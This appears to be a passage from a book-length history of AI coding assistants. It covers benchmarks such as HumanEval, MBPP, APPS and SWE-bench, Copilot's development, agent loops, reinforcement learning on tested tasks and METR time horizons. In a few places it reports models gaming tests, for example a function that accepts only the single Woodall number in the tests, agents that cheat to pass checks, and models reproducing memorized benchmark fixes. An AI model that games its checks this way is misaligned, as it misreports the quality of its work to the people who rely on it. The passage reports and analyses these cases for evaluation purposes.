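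Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 5,000 problems, giving it two worked examples before each. It solved three. Two were simple, such as writing a given algebraic expression as code. The third needed some reasoning, though the model might have memorized the solution or been lucky. Syntax errors, which stop a Python program from running, appeared in about 59% of its programs for the introductory problems, compared with about 3% for the much smaller GPT-Neo after fine-tuning. The version tested belonged to OpenAI's Instruct series, so it may have differed from the one people used in July 2020.

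*GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later tested the original large model on HumanEval. The model scored 0.0% with no worked examples, and 4.6% on Google's set of basic Python problems, where it was given three examples. The zero may be partly due to the form of the test, because models not trained to follow instructions often fail to answer in the expected format.

GPT-3 in 2020 could almost never write a correct Python function from a description alone, yet it could produce page layouts worth filming. Part of the explanation is probably that people making demonstrations could give it examples of exactly the output they wanted. The programming language also matters. A stray space at the start of a line can break a Python program, and Hendrycks and colleagues saw bad formatting spoil programs that would otherwise have worked. JSX, which Shameem's layout generator produced, mostly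 ignores such spacing. The standard for success was also different, since a page only had to look right to satisfy a viewer, while a HumanEval solution has to give the right answer on every test.

### Harder problems, and GitHub's figures for Copilot

HumanEval's problems are short, and most state directly what to compute. APPS, the benchmark from Hendrycks and colleagues, contains 10,000 problems from programming websites, half of them reserved for evaluating models. Their descriptions average 293 words, and they range from simple tasks, such as counting the vowels in a string, to problems from advanced school and university competitions. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem, with an average of 21 tests per problem.

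Codex solved very few of the harder problems. With one sample per problem, it solved 4.1% of introductory problems, 0.14% of interview-level problems and 0.02% of competition problems. With a thousand samples per problem, these figures rose to 25.0%, 3.7% and 3.2%. Some solutions gave no wrong answers but ran too slowly to pass.

Each APPS problem comes with three example inputs and outputs, which the solver may see. Chen and colleagues generated a thousand programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the examples, and sampled one answer from the rest. This solved 22.8% of the introductory problems, over five times the rate for a single unfiltered sample. Like later coding agents, the procedure used the results of running code to improve the answer, but it gave the model no information about what had gone wrong.

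Austin and colleagues conjectured that competition problems were so hard for language models because the way they are written obscures the algorithm needed to solve them. If so, the obstacle was temporary. According to the survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4, with a method called CodeChain, reached 71.1% on the introductory problems, 55.0% on the interview problems and 23.3% on the competition problems. CodeChain dates from 2023, two years after APPS.

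Before launching Copilot in June 2021, GitHub tested it by giving it the opening lines of Python functions and having it write the bodies. Copilot got 43% right on the first try and 57% within ten tries. The Codex paper's figures were lower, at 28.8% and 46.8%, but Copilot used a different version of Codex and GitHub used different functions, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model was better.

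Copilot's success rate rose only from 43% on the first try to 57% within ten tries. If each try had an independent 43% chance of success, at least one of the ten would be correct 99.6% of the time. Copilot instead failed all ten tries on 43% of the functions, so a programmer whose first suggestion was wrong often gained nothing by asking again. "Right about half the time" was accurate as an average across functions, but the chance of success varied widely from one function to another.

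### Google's study of basic programs

Austin and colleagues gave beginner-level programming problems to language models that had not been trained specifically for code. Their benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), has 974 problems written by crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python. A typical problem has a one-sentence description, a solution of about five lines and three tests that the model could see. The largest model had 137 billion parameters and was trained on web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Some of the web pages, such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites, contained code, but the researchers had not added source code files.

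In the main result, this model solved 59.6% of the problems, where a problem counted as solved if any of 80 samples passed the tests. Only about 15 to 17% of individual samples were correct, and many of the solved problems had just one or two correct samples. Austin and colleagues defended the first measure by pointing out that software can discard samples that fail the tests, and described the second as a measure of overall reliability. Both measures are legitimate, but a user who requested a single program would have received an incorrect one about five times in six.

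The study also gives some evidence on the 2020 dispute about whether changes of wording would break these systems. The researchers edited unclear problems, mostly by adding missing details or giving functions a more conventional form, and corrected some of the tests. Of 100 problems tried in both versions, the largest model solved 63 before the editing and 79 after it. The share of single samples that were correct rose from 21% to 32%. About two of the 16 additional successes came on problems that nobody had changed, so part of the gain was due to sampling luck. The model solved 60% of the problems with one set of worked examples and far fewer with many other sets. These results give some support to the skeptic who expected the Build system to depend on careful phrasing, at least for this model, though most of the wording that helped would also have helped a human programmer.

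Over 63% of the largest model's failures were programs that ran but produced a wrong answer, rather than programs that hit a syntax error or crashed. The faulty discount at Build was an error of this kind.

#### Help from people

In a separate experiment, people helped the model with 50 of the problems. They could send up to four one-sentence hints, which could mention names from the code but not include large pieces of it. Without help, the model solved 30% in a single attempt. One hint raised this to 55%, and four raised it to over 65%. A single hint helped more than allowing the model five attempts, and the model solved ten problems only with human help.

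In one problem, the description called for counting the most common words in a dictionary, but the tests expected the four most common, in descending order. The model missed this even with the tests in its context, but rewrote the function correctly after the person explained it. People also corrected simple errors easily, for example by pointing out a missing import. The model responded poorly to instructions to return to an earlier version, and did worse as the conversation grew longer.

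This is an early form of the exchange users now have with coding assistants. It partly answers the complaint that plain language is too ambiguous for programming, because a vague request did less harm when somebody could correct the result. But that person had to understand the tests and see what was wrong, so the 65% measures the performance of the model and the person together.

#### Predicting what a program does

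Austin and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict what a correct program would output for a given input. From the code alone, it was right 16.4% of the time. The best result, 28.8%, came from the code plus two examples of inputs and outputs. A plain description plus the two examples, without the code, gave 28.6%. Although the code determines the output completely, it added almost nothing to what the model could guess from the examples. Fine-tuning on this task only raised the result from code alone to 20.8%.

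A model that cannot trace a five-line function has little chance of finding its own mistakes by rereading its code. This was a serious limitation for the tools of 2021, which wrote code but did not run it. Later assistants avoided much of this problem by running the program and reading the output.

### Longer requests and mixed-up variables

Most of these problems require one or two operations, and real requests often require more. To measure the effect of length, Chen and colleagues defined 13 simple text operations, such as converting text to lowercase or removing every third character, and chained them together in docstrings of increasing length. Each additional step cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three, so adding four steps would cut it by a factor of roughly 16 to 81.

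The operations in a long chain were no harder than those in a short one. According to the paper, a human programmer who can write two such steps can write ten, but Codex's risk of error grew with each step, as in the earlier calculation for expressions. Success on a short demonstration was therefore little evidence of how Codex would handle a request several times as long, even if every part was easy. The agents of 2026 carry out tasks with far more steps, helped by running the code as they go.

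Codex also applied operations to the wrong variables. One docstring described a function that takes four numbers, adds 3 to the second, subtracts 4 from the first and the fourth, and returns the product of all four. Codex changed the first and second correctly but left the fourth alone and returned the product of only the third and fourth. For the inputs 5, 1, 2 and 6, its function returns 12 instead of 16. The program runs, and its first two lines look right, but the function never uses their results.

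Codex's calls to functions that do not exist, mentioned earlier, at least cause an error as soon as the program reaches the line. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" warned that inexperienced programmers in particular might rely too much on code that only looks right. Its experiments with bugs in the prompt, discussed with the evidence on insecure code, were another reason for caution.

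### Recall or composition

Critics of the Build demonstration had suspected that the model was retrieving code someone else had written. OpenAI's main precaution against this was to write the HumanEval problems by hand, because Codex's training data included much of the public code on GitHub. More than ten repositories there held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a source for APPS. OpenAI had collected the training data in May 2020, before the GPT-3 demonstrations that inspired HumanEval, so Codex could not have trained on the benchmark's problems.

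Codex could have trained on problems very similar to the hand-written ones in HumanEval. Thousands of people have written code that adds one to every number in a list, for example, and Chen and colleagues acknowledged that writing the problems by hand did not guarantee that they were new. Hand-writing rules out the possibility that the exact question and its answer are both in the training data, but it does not show how much a solution differs from familiar code.

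The second piece of evidence is a 2021 study by Ziegler, cited in the Codex paper, which found that fewer than 0.1% of generated pieces of code appeared to match the training data verbatim. The matching code consisted of common expressions and conventions that recur throughout that data. This suggests that wholesale copying was rare, but a search for identical text can miss a copied function with renamed variables. The average rate can also be low even if a few famous passages are copied often, and users later accused Copilot of reproducing source code from the video game Quake without attribution. Even at a rate of one in a thousand, somebody who receives 1,000 suggestions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one match.

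Austin and colleagues searched the training documents for lines from the MBPP reference solutions, leaving out lines that occur repeatedly within MBPP. For 32 of the 974 problems (3.3%), more than half of the solution's lines appeared in a single training document. That is much too few for copying whole solutions to account for a 59.6% success rate. As with the Ziegler figure, the search would miss paraphrased solutions.

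Hendrycks and colleagues instead argued that models that were only memorizing would do equally well on easy and hard problems, whereas the models they tested did much worse on hard ones. This argument is weaker than it looks, because more people have solved easy problems and posted the solutions online, so a model that relied on memory would also do better on them. The researchers had also removed likely overlaps from the training data of their GPT-2 models but not from that of GPT-Neo, the best performer.

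The errors are more revealing than these overall figures. One MBPP problem was to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, so that 1, 9 and 5 give 951. The model returned the largest digit, which is the answer to a much more common exercise. Asked to reverse only the vowels in a string, it found the vowels but did not reverse them. Austin and colleagues called these "linguistic off-by-one" errors. One would expect such errors if the model tended to solve a familiar problem whenever the new one resembled it.

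Retrieval, however, is a poor explanation for Codex's successes on OpenAI's chains of text operations. Thirteen operations make more than 150,000 different five-step chains, even without repeats, and nobody would have had a reason to write most of them. When Codex got one right, it had to combine the operations itself. The receipt function at Build is also hard to explain by retrieval, because it called a helper specific to its file.

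On this evidence, the early models probably did compose new programs from familiar parts, but they did so unreliably and tended to fall back on well-known solutions when a request was unusual. Context-aware code generation needs this ability to compose, so the critics who called the output a search result were wrong about what was possible, though they were closer to the truth about how often composition worked.

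### Stricter tests

In all these scores, a program counts as correct if it passes the tests. Austin and colleagues checked whether such programs were actually correct in a sample of their own results. One MBPP problem was to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. All of the model's solutions deleted every occurrence, and they passed because the character appeared at most twice in the strings used by the three tests. The researchers wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model had solved 33 of these problems under the original tests but solved 29 under the new ones, so about 12% of the apparent successes were wrong.

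In rare cases in 2021, the model exploited the tests more directly. One problem called for a function that recognizes Woodall numbers, a sequence of integers. The only Woodall number in the tests was 383, and the model wrote a function that accepted 383 and rejected everything else. Any automatic scoring counts such programs as correct.

HumanEval received the same scrutiny two years later. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a system that generates additional tests. ChatGPT first proposes difficult inputs for each problem. A program then produces many variations, for instance by changing a number by one or repeating an item in a list, and discards any that the function should never receive. The system compares the output of each generated solution with that of a correct reference solution on all the inputs. The added inputs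 raised the average number of tests per problem from about 10 to 764.

GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% (145 problems) to 76.2% (125 problems), and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. One of ChatGPT's wrong solutions was a function meant to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted the elements but then converted the result to a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order. The original tests happened not to expose this error.

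About 14% of the GPT-4 answers that had originally passed failed the stricter tests, as did 13% of ChatGPT's. Google's estimate, for a different model and different problems, was similar at 12%. Liu and colleagues did not test Codex. If its losses were similar, its score would have been closer to 25% than 28.8%, a small drop that would not change the comparison with GPT-3.

The reference solutions had faults as well. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of the 164, ten of them logic errors. One function for checking dates rejected 31 December 1999 because a condition was missing brackets, and none of the original tests caught the error. These human-written solutions thus contained the same sort of mistake that the benchmark was supposed to detect, even though the functions were short.

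### When HumanEval stopped separating models

Stricter tests do not help with contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data. Codex was not affected, but OpenAI then published HumanEval on GitHub, where developers collect code for training. Training data collected since then may include both the problems and their solutions. If a model has memorized a correct solution, it will pass whether it is checked with ten tests or 764. A high HumanEval score is therefore weaker evidence of programming ability for recent models than it was in 2021.

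By 2023, scores on pass@100, the measure on which Codex had looked most impressive, were also too close to the maximum to distinguish a clearly stronger model from a weaker one. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama reached 95.0% with a hundred samples per problem, and ChatGPT reached 94.0%. With one sample, Code Llama scored 52.0% and ChatGPT 69.4%.

Single-sample scores took longer to converge, but HumanEval has only 164 problems. A model at 93% solves five more problems than a model at 90%, and chance could easily produce that difference. The same caution applies to Liu and colleagues' finding that HumanEval had misranked some models. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, solved three fewer problems than ChatGPT under the original tests and six more under the stricter ones. Gaps this small are more a reason to distrust both rankings than to believe the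 second.

The way researchers posed the questions could affect scores more than the choice of leading model did. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 66.3% on HumanEval, and a November version scored 84.6%. The June version of GPT-3.5 scored 80.0%, compared with 66.4% for the June version of GPT-4, even though GPT-4 did better on most of the study's other tests.

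HumanEval could separate a model that got almost no functions right from one that got more than a quarter right. Once the best models could write most short functions correctly, researchers needed harder tasks, which they took from real software projects in benchmarks such as SWE-bench.

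## From completing functions to changing whole projects

In a HumanEval problem, everything the model needs appears directly above the function it has to write. In a working project, the relevant code may be in any of several hundred files, and part of the job is finding it. Assistants took about five years to go from writing single functions to changing projects of that size. Much of the progress came from better models, but much also came from the software around them, which selects the context and controls what is done with the output. GitHub began working on both tasks in the summer of 2020.

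### GitHub's experiments with GPT-3

Albert Ziegler, a machine learning engineer at GitHub, recalled in *Inside GitHub*, the company's account of Copilot's development, that every six months or so someone would ask in a meeting whether to try general code generation. Until GPT-3, the answer was always that the models couldn't do it. Thomas Dohmke, later GitHub's chief executive, described in *Copilots Everywhere* (Dohmke and Yan, 2024) a video call that a group of engineers held in June 2020, during the pandemic lockdown. Oege de Moor typed requests into the model while the others dictated or watched. The surprise was that the model, which had no built-in grammar of JavaScript, put the curly braces in the right places and could also write Python.

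GitHub followed this up with two tests. In the first, the model had to solve self-contained programming exercises submitted by senior engineers. In the second, researchers removed the bodies of functions from open-source Python projects and had the model write them again. At first the model solved about half of the exercises. GitHub and OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 for this work, and by August 2020 the new model solved 92% of the exercises and about 52% of the open-source functions, according to Dohmke's interview in Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*.

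GitHub's account does not say how many attempts the model got, so the 92% cannot be fairly compared with Codex's 28.8% on HumanEval. The gap between 92% and 52% is more informative because both figures come from the same model. Dohmke attributed the gap to how much each task specified. A job interview exercise states what the code should do, while a function in a real project depends on the surrounding code for much of that information. GitHub therefore had evidence, a year before Copilot's preview, that success on exercises overstated success on project code.

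That August, de Moor, Ziegler and several colleagues circulated an internal paper called "An Automated AI Programmer: Fact or Fiction?". In *The AI Evolution*, Mario Rodriguez, who took charge of Copilot in 2023, called the paper a catalyst for Copilot (Rodriguez, 2023). Many people at GitHub thought the answer was fiction, and the company argued for some time about what the product should be.

Two early designs failed. One was a chatbot, which reached the prototype stage, that would answer programming questions with code ready to run. The other put the model into pull requests, proposed changes that other people review before they become part of a project. Rodriguez said, "It was not good in there." The design that worked showed the model's suggestion as gray text at the cursor, which the programmer could accept with the Tab key or ignore by typing on. Ziegler recalled that once the team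 had tried this, they forgot about questions and answers.

Dohmke explained that putting the model into autocompletion was a way of getting around its mistakes. Programmers already expected completions to be wrong much of the time, and they could dismiss a bad suggestion at a glance, whereas a reviewer has to spend time understanding a bad pull request. The suggestions also had to be fast, and Rodriguez said that the Codex model often responded in under 100 milliseconds. GitHub had found a product that did not need a reliable model, but it had not made the model reliable. Chat returned to Copilot in 2023 and pull requests in 2025, after the models had improved.

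### How the software gathers context

The model behind Copilot could only continue a document. John Berryman, a researcher on the team, described the job as writing a "pseudo-document" whose natural continuation is the code the programmer wants. The file up to the cursor is the obvious choice, but it gives the model almost nothing at the top of a new file, and early versions of Copilot sometimes suggested Python in a C# project. The engineers first added a line naming the language. About a month later they found that the file's path worked better, because a name such as `connectiondatabase.py` shows the language and also indicates that the code will probably need a database library.

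Programmers often add code to the middle of a file, but a model trained only to continue text cannot use the code below the cursor. If an unfinished function already ends with `return round(total, 2)`, a model that receives only the lines above may store the sum in a variable called `result`, and the function will crash. Fill-in-the-middle training, which OpenAI researchers described in 2022, solves this by rearranging the training data. Software cuts a file at two random points and writes out the beginning, then the end, then the middle, with markers between them. The model still predicts the next token, but it already has the end in its context when it predicts the middle. In an editor, the software supplies the text before and after the cursor, and the model generates what goes between them.

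**Neighboring tabs.** The helper that the model called at Build was in the same file. In most projects it would be somewhere else, and the programmer would switch to another tab to look it up. Ziegler built a component that scans the other files open in the editor for text similar to the code around the cursor and copies the best matches into the document. If the tax helper from the earlier example were in its own file, the model might receive this:

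```python
# Path: shop/orders.py
# Similar code from shop/prices.py:
#   def price_with_tax(price):
#       return round(price * 1.2, 2)

def order_total(prices):
    """Add up the prices, each with tax."""
```

The team had talked about using other files since the start of the project but had produced no more than a draft. When the component worked, Berryman called the effect on acceptance "a huge lift". The component could help only if the programmer had opened the right file.

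Retrieval removes that condition. A common version splits the whole project into pieces and uses a neural network to turn each piece into a list of numbers, with related pieces getting similar lists. It converts the programmer's question the same way and copies the pieces with the most similar lists into the model's context. The chat window GitHub added to Copilot in early 2023 used retrieval to draw on what was available in the editor.

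Searching an unfamiliar project is hard because it requires knowing what to look for. In 2023, Rodriguez asked an audience to imagine adding a feature flag, a switch that turns part of a program on or off, to a project they had never seen. A programmer would decide what to search for based on experience and guesses about how such projects are usually organized. Rodriguez thought AI was still far behind people at this. A system that searches only once, before the model starts writing, also can't try again if it misses the relevant code.

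Copilot Workspace, which GitHub was testing in 2024, started from a task rather than a place in the code. Given an issue (a bug report or request from the project's public list), it described what the program currently did and what it should do instead. It then listed the files to change and how to change them, and finally wrote the changes. The programmer could edit the text at every stage, and so could catch a misunderstanding before it became code. As Dohmke and Yan discussed, the tool was meant for people facing a project of more than a thousand files, who may spend longer finding the right place to edit than typing. GitHub has since ended the preview.

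An agent receives the task and a set of tools. It can list the files, search them for a word, open one and choose what to open next based on what it finds there. If a search turns up nothing useful, it can try another. It therefore depends much less on someone else's guess about what is relevant. However, the run takes longer and fills more of the context window, which can reduce accuracy. GitHub released an agent mode for Copilot in February 2025, and OpenAI released its new Codex that April.

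### One bug, step by step

The model inside an agent still only writes text. A program called a scaffold gives it a list of the tools it may use and instructions for requesting them. When the model writes a request, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the context and lets the model continue. The run ends when the model writes that it has finished or when it reaches a limit on time or tokens.

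Suppose a customer of the shop in the earlier examples reports that three items at 0.99 each come to 3.56 at checkout, although their prices with tax add up to 3.57. A run might go like this.

1. The agent reads the report, which mentions no file or function.
2. It searches the project for "total", gets a list of matches and opens `shop/orders.py`, where it finds this function:

```python
def order_total(prices):
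    """Add up the prices, each with tax."""
    return price_with_tax(sum(prices))
```

3. It writes a test that expects 3.57 for the three items and runs it. The test fails with 3.56, which confirms the report.
4. It edits the last line to tax each price separately: `return sum(add_tax(p) for p in prices)`.
5. It runs the test again, and Python stops with the message `NameError: name 'add_tax' is not defined`.
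6. It searches for "tax", finds `price_with_tax` in `shop/prices.py`, corrects the line and runs all the project's tests. They pass.

An agent of 2026 would seldom get the helper's name wrong with the old line in its context, but the mistake shows how the loop helps. Codex in 2021 also called functions that did not exist, and the programmer had to notice. In the loop, the error message is added to the agent's context and identifies both the line and the problem.

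The wrong total is harder to detect because it produces no error message. The agent could find it only by comparing the program's output with the correct total, which the customer had supplied. If the report had said only that "totals look off", the agent would have had to work out the correct total from the docstring.

Results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports described below, give some evidence of how much the loop helps. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a small set of commands for searching files, editing them and running programs, and it solved about 12.5% of the tasks. The same model solved about 1.3% when it received files chosen by a retrieval system and had to write its change in one go.

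### Many attempts and one checked result

Software can test a model's code and discard the attempts that fail, so even an unreliable model can produce a reliable result. OpenAI had already filtered Codex's samples this way in 2021. An agent usually makes its attempts one after another, so each attempt can use the errors from the previous one.

How well this works depends on the tests. Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability *p*, and that the tests accept every correct program but also a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. If the software keeps going until an attempt passes, the chance that this attempt is really correct is

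*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Attempts that are correct | Tests accept 1% of wrong programs | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 91% | 67% |
| 20% | 96% | 71% | 33% |
| 2% | 67% | 17% | 4% |

With perfect tests, *f* is zero and any program that passes is correct, even if the model gets only one attempt in fifty right. With no tests, *f* is one, and the chosen program is no more likely to be correct than a single attempt. Between these extremes, weak tests do the most harm on the hardest tasks, where the model writes many wrong programs for each correct one. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't change the chance that a passing program is correct, because the number of attempts does not appear in the formula.

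The 50% column is plausible. Liu and colleagues' stricter tests exposed 39 wrong programs among GPT-4's HumanEval answers, and the original tests had accepted 20 of them, about half.

Real attempts are also less independent than the formula assumes, as Copilot's ten tries showed. If a model misunderstands a request and writes its own tests, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding, and incorrect code will then pass them. Agents also sometimes cheat to pass tests, a problem that belongs with the evidence on misleading code.

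Tests cover only behavior, too, so they would also accept a fix that copied the tax rate into `order_total`.

### Training on tasks with checkable answers

Fine-tuning on public code teaches a model to write what programmers usually wrote. The model gets little practice recovering from errors, because people mostly publish code after fixing it. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own attempts. The model tries a task several times, software tests each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

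In a simple version, attempt *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters in proportion to

(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) ∇ log *P*(attempt *i*),

where *r̄* is the average reward for all attempts at that task, and the term with ∇ is the direction of adjustment that most increases the probability of the attempt. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all eight pass. Useful tasks are therefore the ones the model can solve sometimes.

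Codex had solved many more HumanEval problems when given a hundred attempts than when given one. Reinforcement learning narrows that gap by making the occasional success more common on the first attempt. For an agent, an attempt is the entire run, including the searches, edits and test results. A step such as running the tests before finishing becomes more common if runs that include it succeed more often, without anyone having to write examples of it. OpenAI used this kind of training on coding tasks for codex-1, the first model behind its 2025 agent.

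The method depends on having an automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning had driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check solutions, but was harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The method is also vulnerable to the problem in the table above, because training rewards a wrong program as much as a correct one if the tests accept it.

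### SWE-bench and its decline

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-bench in 2023. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a reported issue and the pull request that resolved it. The model receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a change to the code.

The change must then pass two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passed before and should still pass, to check that the change has not broken anything else.

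In the first results, Claude 2, the best model in the study, solved only 1.96% of the tasks when a retrieval system selected the files, and 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the human programmer had changed. Finding the right files was therefore an obstacle, but the model still failed at most tasks when it was removed. GPT-4 was already writing most HumanEval functions correctly that year, so skill with short functions was evidently a poor guide to this kind of work.

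Some of the failures came from flaws in the benchmark. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to each task, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. Scores on this set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. The best score reached 80.9%. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

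One reason was that many of the remaining tasks were unfair. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution might not have. For example, one task was to fix a program that draws diagrams of code but ignored Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the task had not mentioned. For example, a pull request for the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three problems, and the benchmark tested all three but described only one.

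The faulty tasks in this audit number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every task except these would score about 84%, barely above the best published result. Small differences between top scores could therefore be very weak evidence of differences in skill.

They could also reflect memory, which was OpenAI's other reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the Django web framework had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models from different companies for memorized material, over as many as 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks or solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, returned the task's description and the complete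 fix.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases. Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified now carries the label "Flawed".

Memorization of published fixes may explain part of the earlier rise from 2% to around 80%, but hardly all of it, and agents have made similar gains on private tasks. The audit is a reason to ignore the last few percentage points of improvement and to be careful with any benchmark whose answers are public.

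### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed SWE-bench's tests. FrontierCode measures whether changes meet the maintainers' higher standard. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, launched version 2.0 of the benchmark on 27 October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published with the model in November.

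The strongest model in the comparison still fell short on about half of the benchmark. This result can't be subtracted from a SWE-bench score, because the tasks are different and probably harder. Maintainers' standards are also harder to use as a reward in training, because tests alone cannot measure them.

### Time horizons

A score of 49% on one benchmark and 81% on another have no common unit. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, which makes it possible to put results from 2019 and 2026 on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate instead. The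 agent then makes six runs at each task, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%, so an agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance at a task that would take a person two hours. The horizon measures the person's time rather than the agent's, and the agent is usually several times faster.

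#### Half the time is not very often

Few people would rely on a tool that fails half the time, so METR also reports the horizon at 80% success. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to the METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The previous best at 80% was 20 minutes, shared by o3 and Claude Opus 4.

These two figures determine the whole curve for GPT-5, with *b* at about 0.8. The curve gives a 66% chance of success on one-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks. Extending it to 99% success gives a horizon of around half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. The half-minute figure is only an extrapolation, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

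The 50% is an average across tasks, like Codex's 28.8%. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Retrying would help only with the last group.

#### The trend since 2019

GPT-2, which Jackson adapted for Deep TabNine, had a time horizon of about two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had reached about an hour. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, both of which the agent loop depends on.

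At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, about five hours. Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours a few weeks later. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but wrote in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast already looked too cautious (Cotra, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, roughly half of METR's original estimate of seven.

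Estimates of long horizons are much less precise than estimates of short ones, because few tasks are long enough to test them. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had expanded its task set that January from 170 to 228 tasks, and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer set with longer tasks.

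Two outside checks support the general trend but cast doubt on the exact numbers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the difference between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

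*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questioned the time-horizon scale. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, it found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length above that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the progress since early 2025 more impressive, because it took place in the range where difficulty rises with length.

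#### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR times people who are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone familiar with the code might need much less time. The tasks are also cleaner than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

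METR's November study included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference is very large. Naam compared figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI in their own research work with METR-style horizons for the same models. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also compared a 26.7-hour horizon for the best models at the start of September 2026 with the companies' figures and got ratios of 133 and 177, which imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

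The larger ratios are probably too high. Naam had no METR measurements for these models and estimated their horizons from scores on a general index of AI capability. The estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success is about the same as the horizon METR measured in November at 50% success. If the 80% horizon were shorter than the 50% horizon by the same factor as GPT-5's, it would be about five hours, which is 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam also discusses the objection that some requests in real use may be impossible, which would lower any worker's success rate.

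A factor of 25 is still large. It suggests that an agent that can often finish a well-defined, day-long task may be dependable in ordinary use only for tasks that take a person a few minutes.

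## Insecure and misleading code

Time horizons, like most of the measurements so far, depend on automatic checks, which miss some faults. A program can give the right answer on every input anyone tries and still let a stranger read the customer database. Warnings about such faults began in 2020, before Copilot existed.

### Private data and weak encryption

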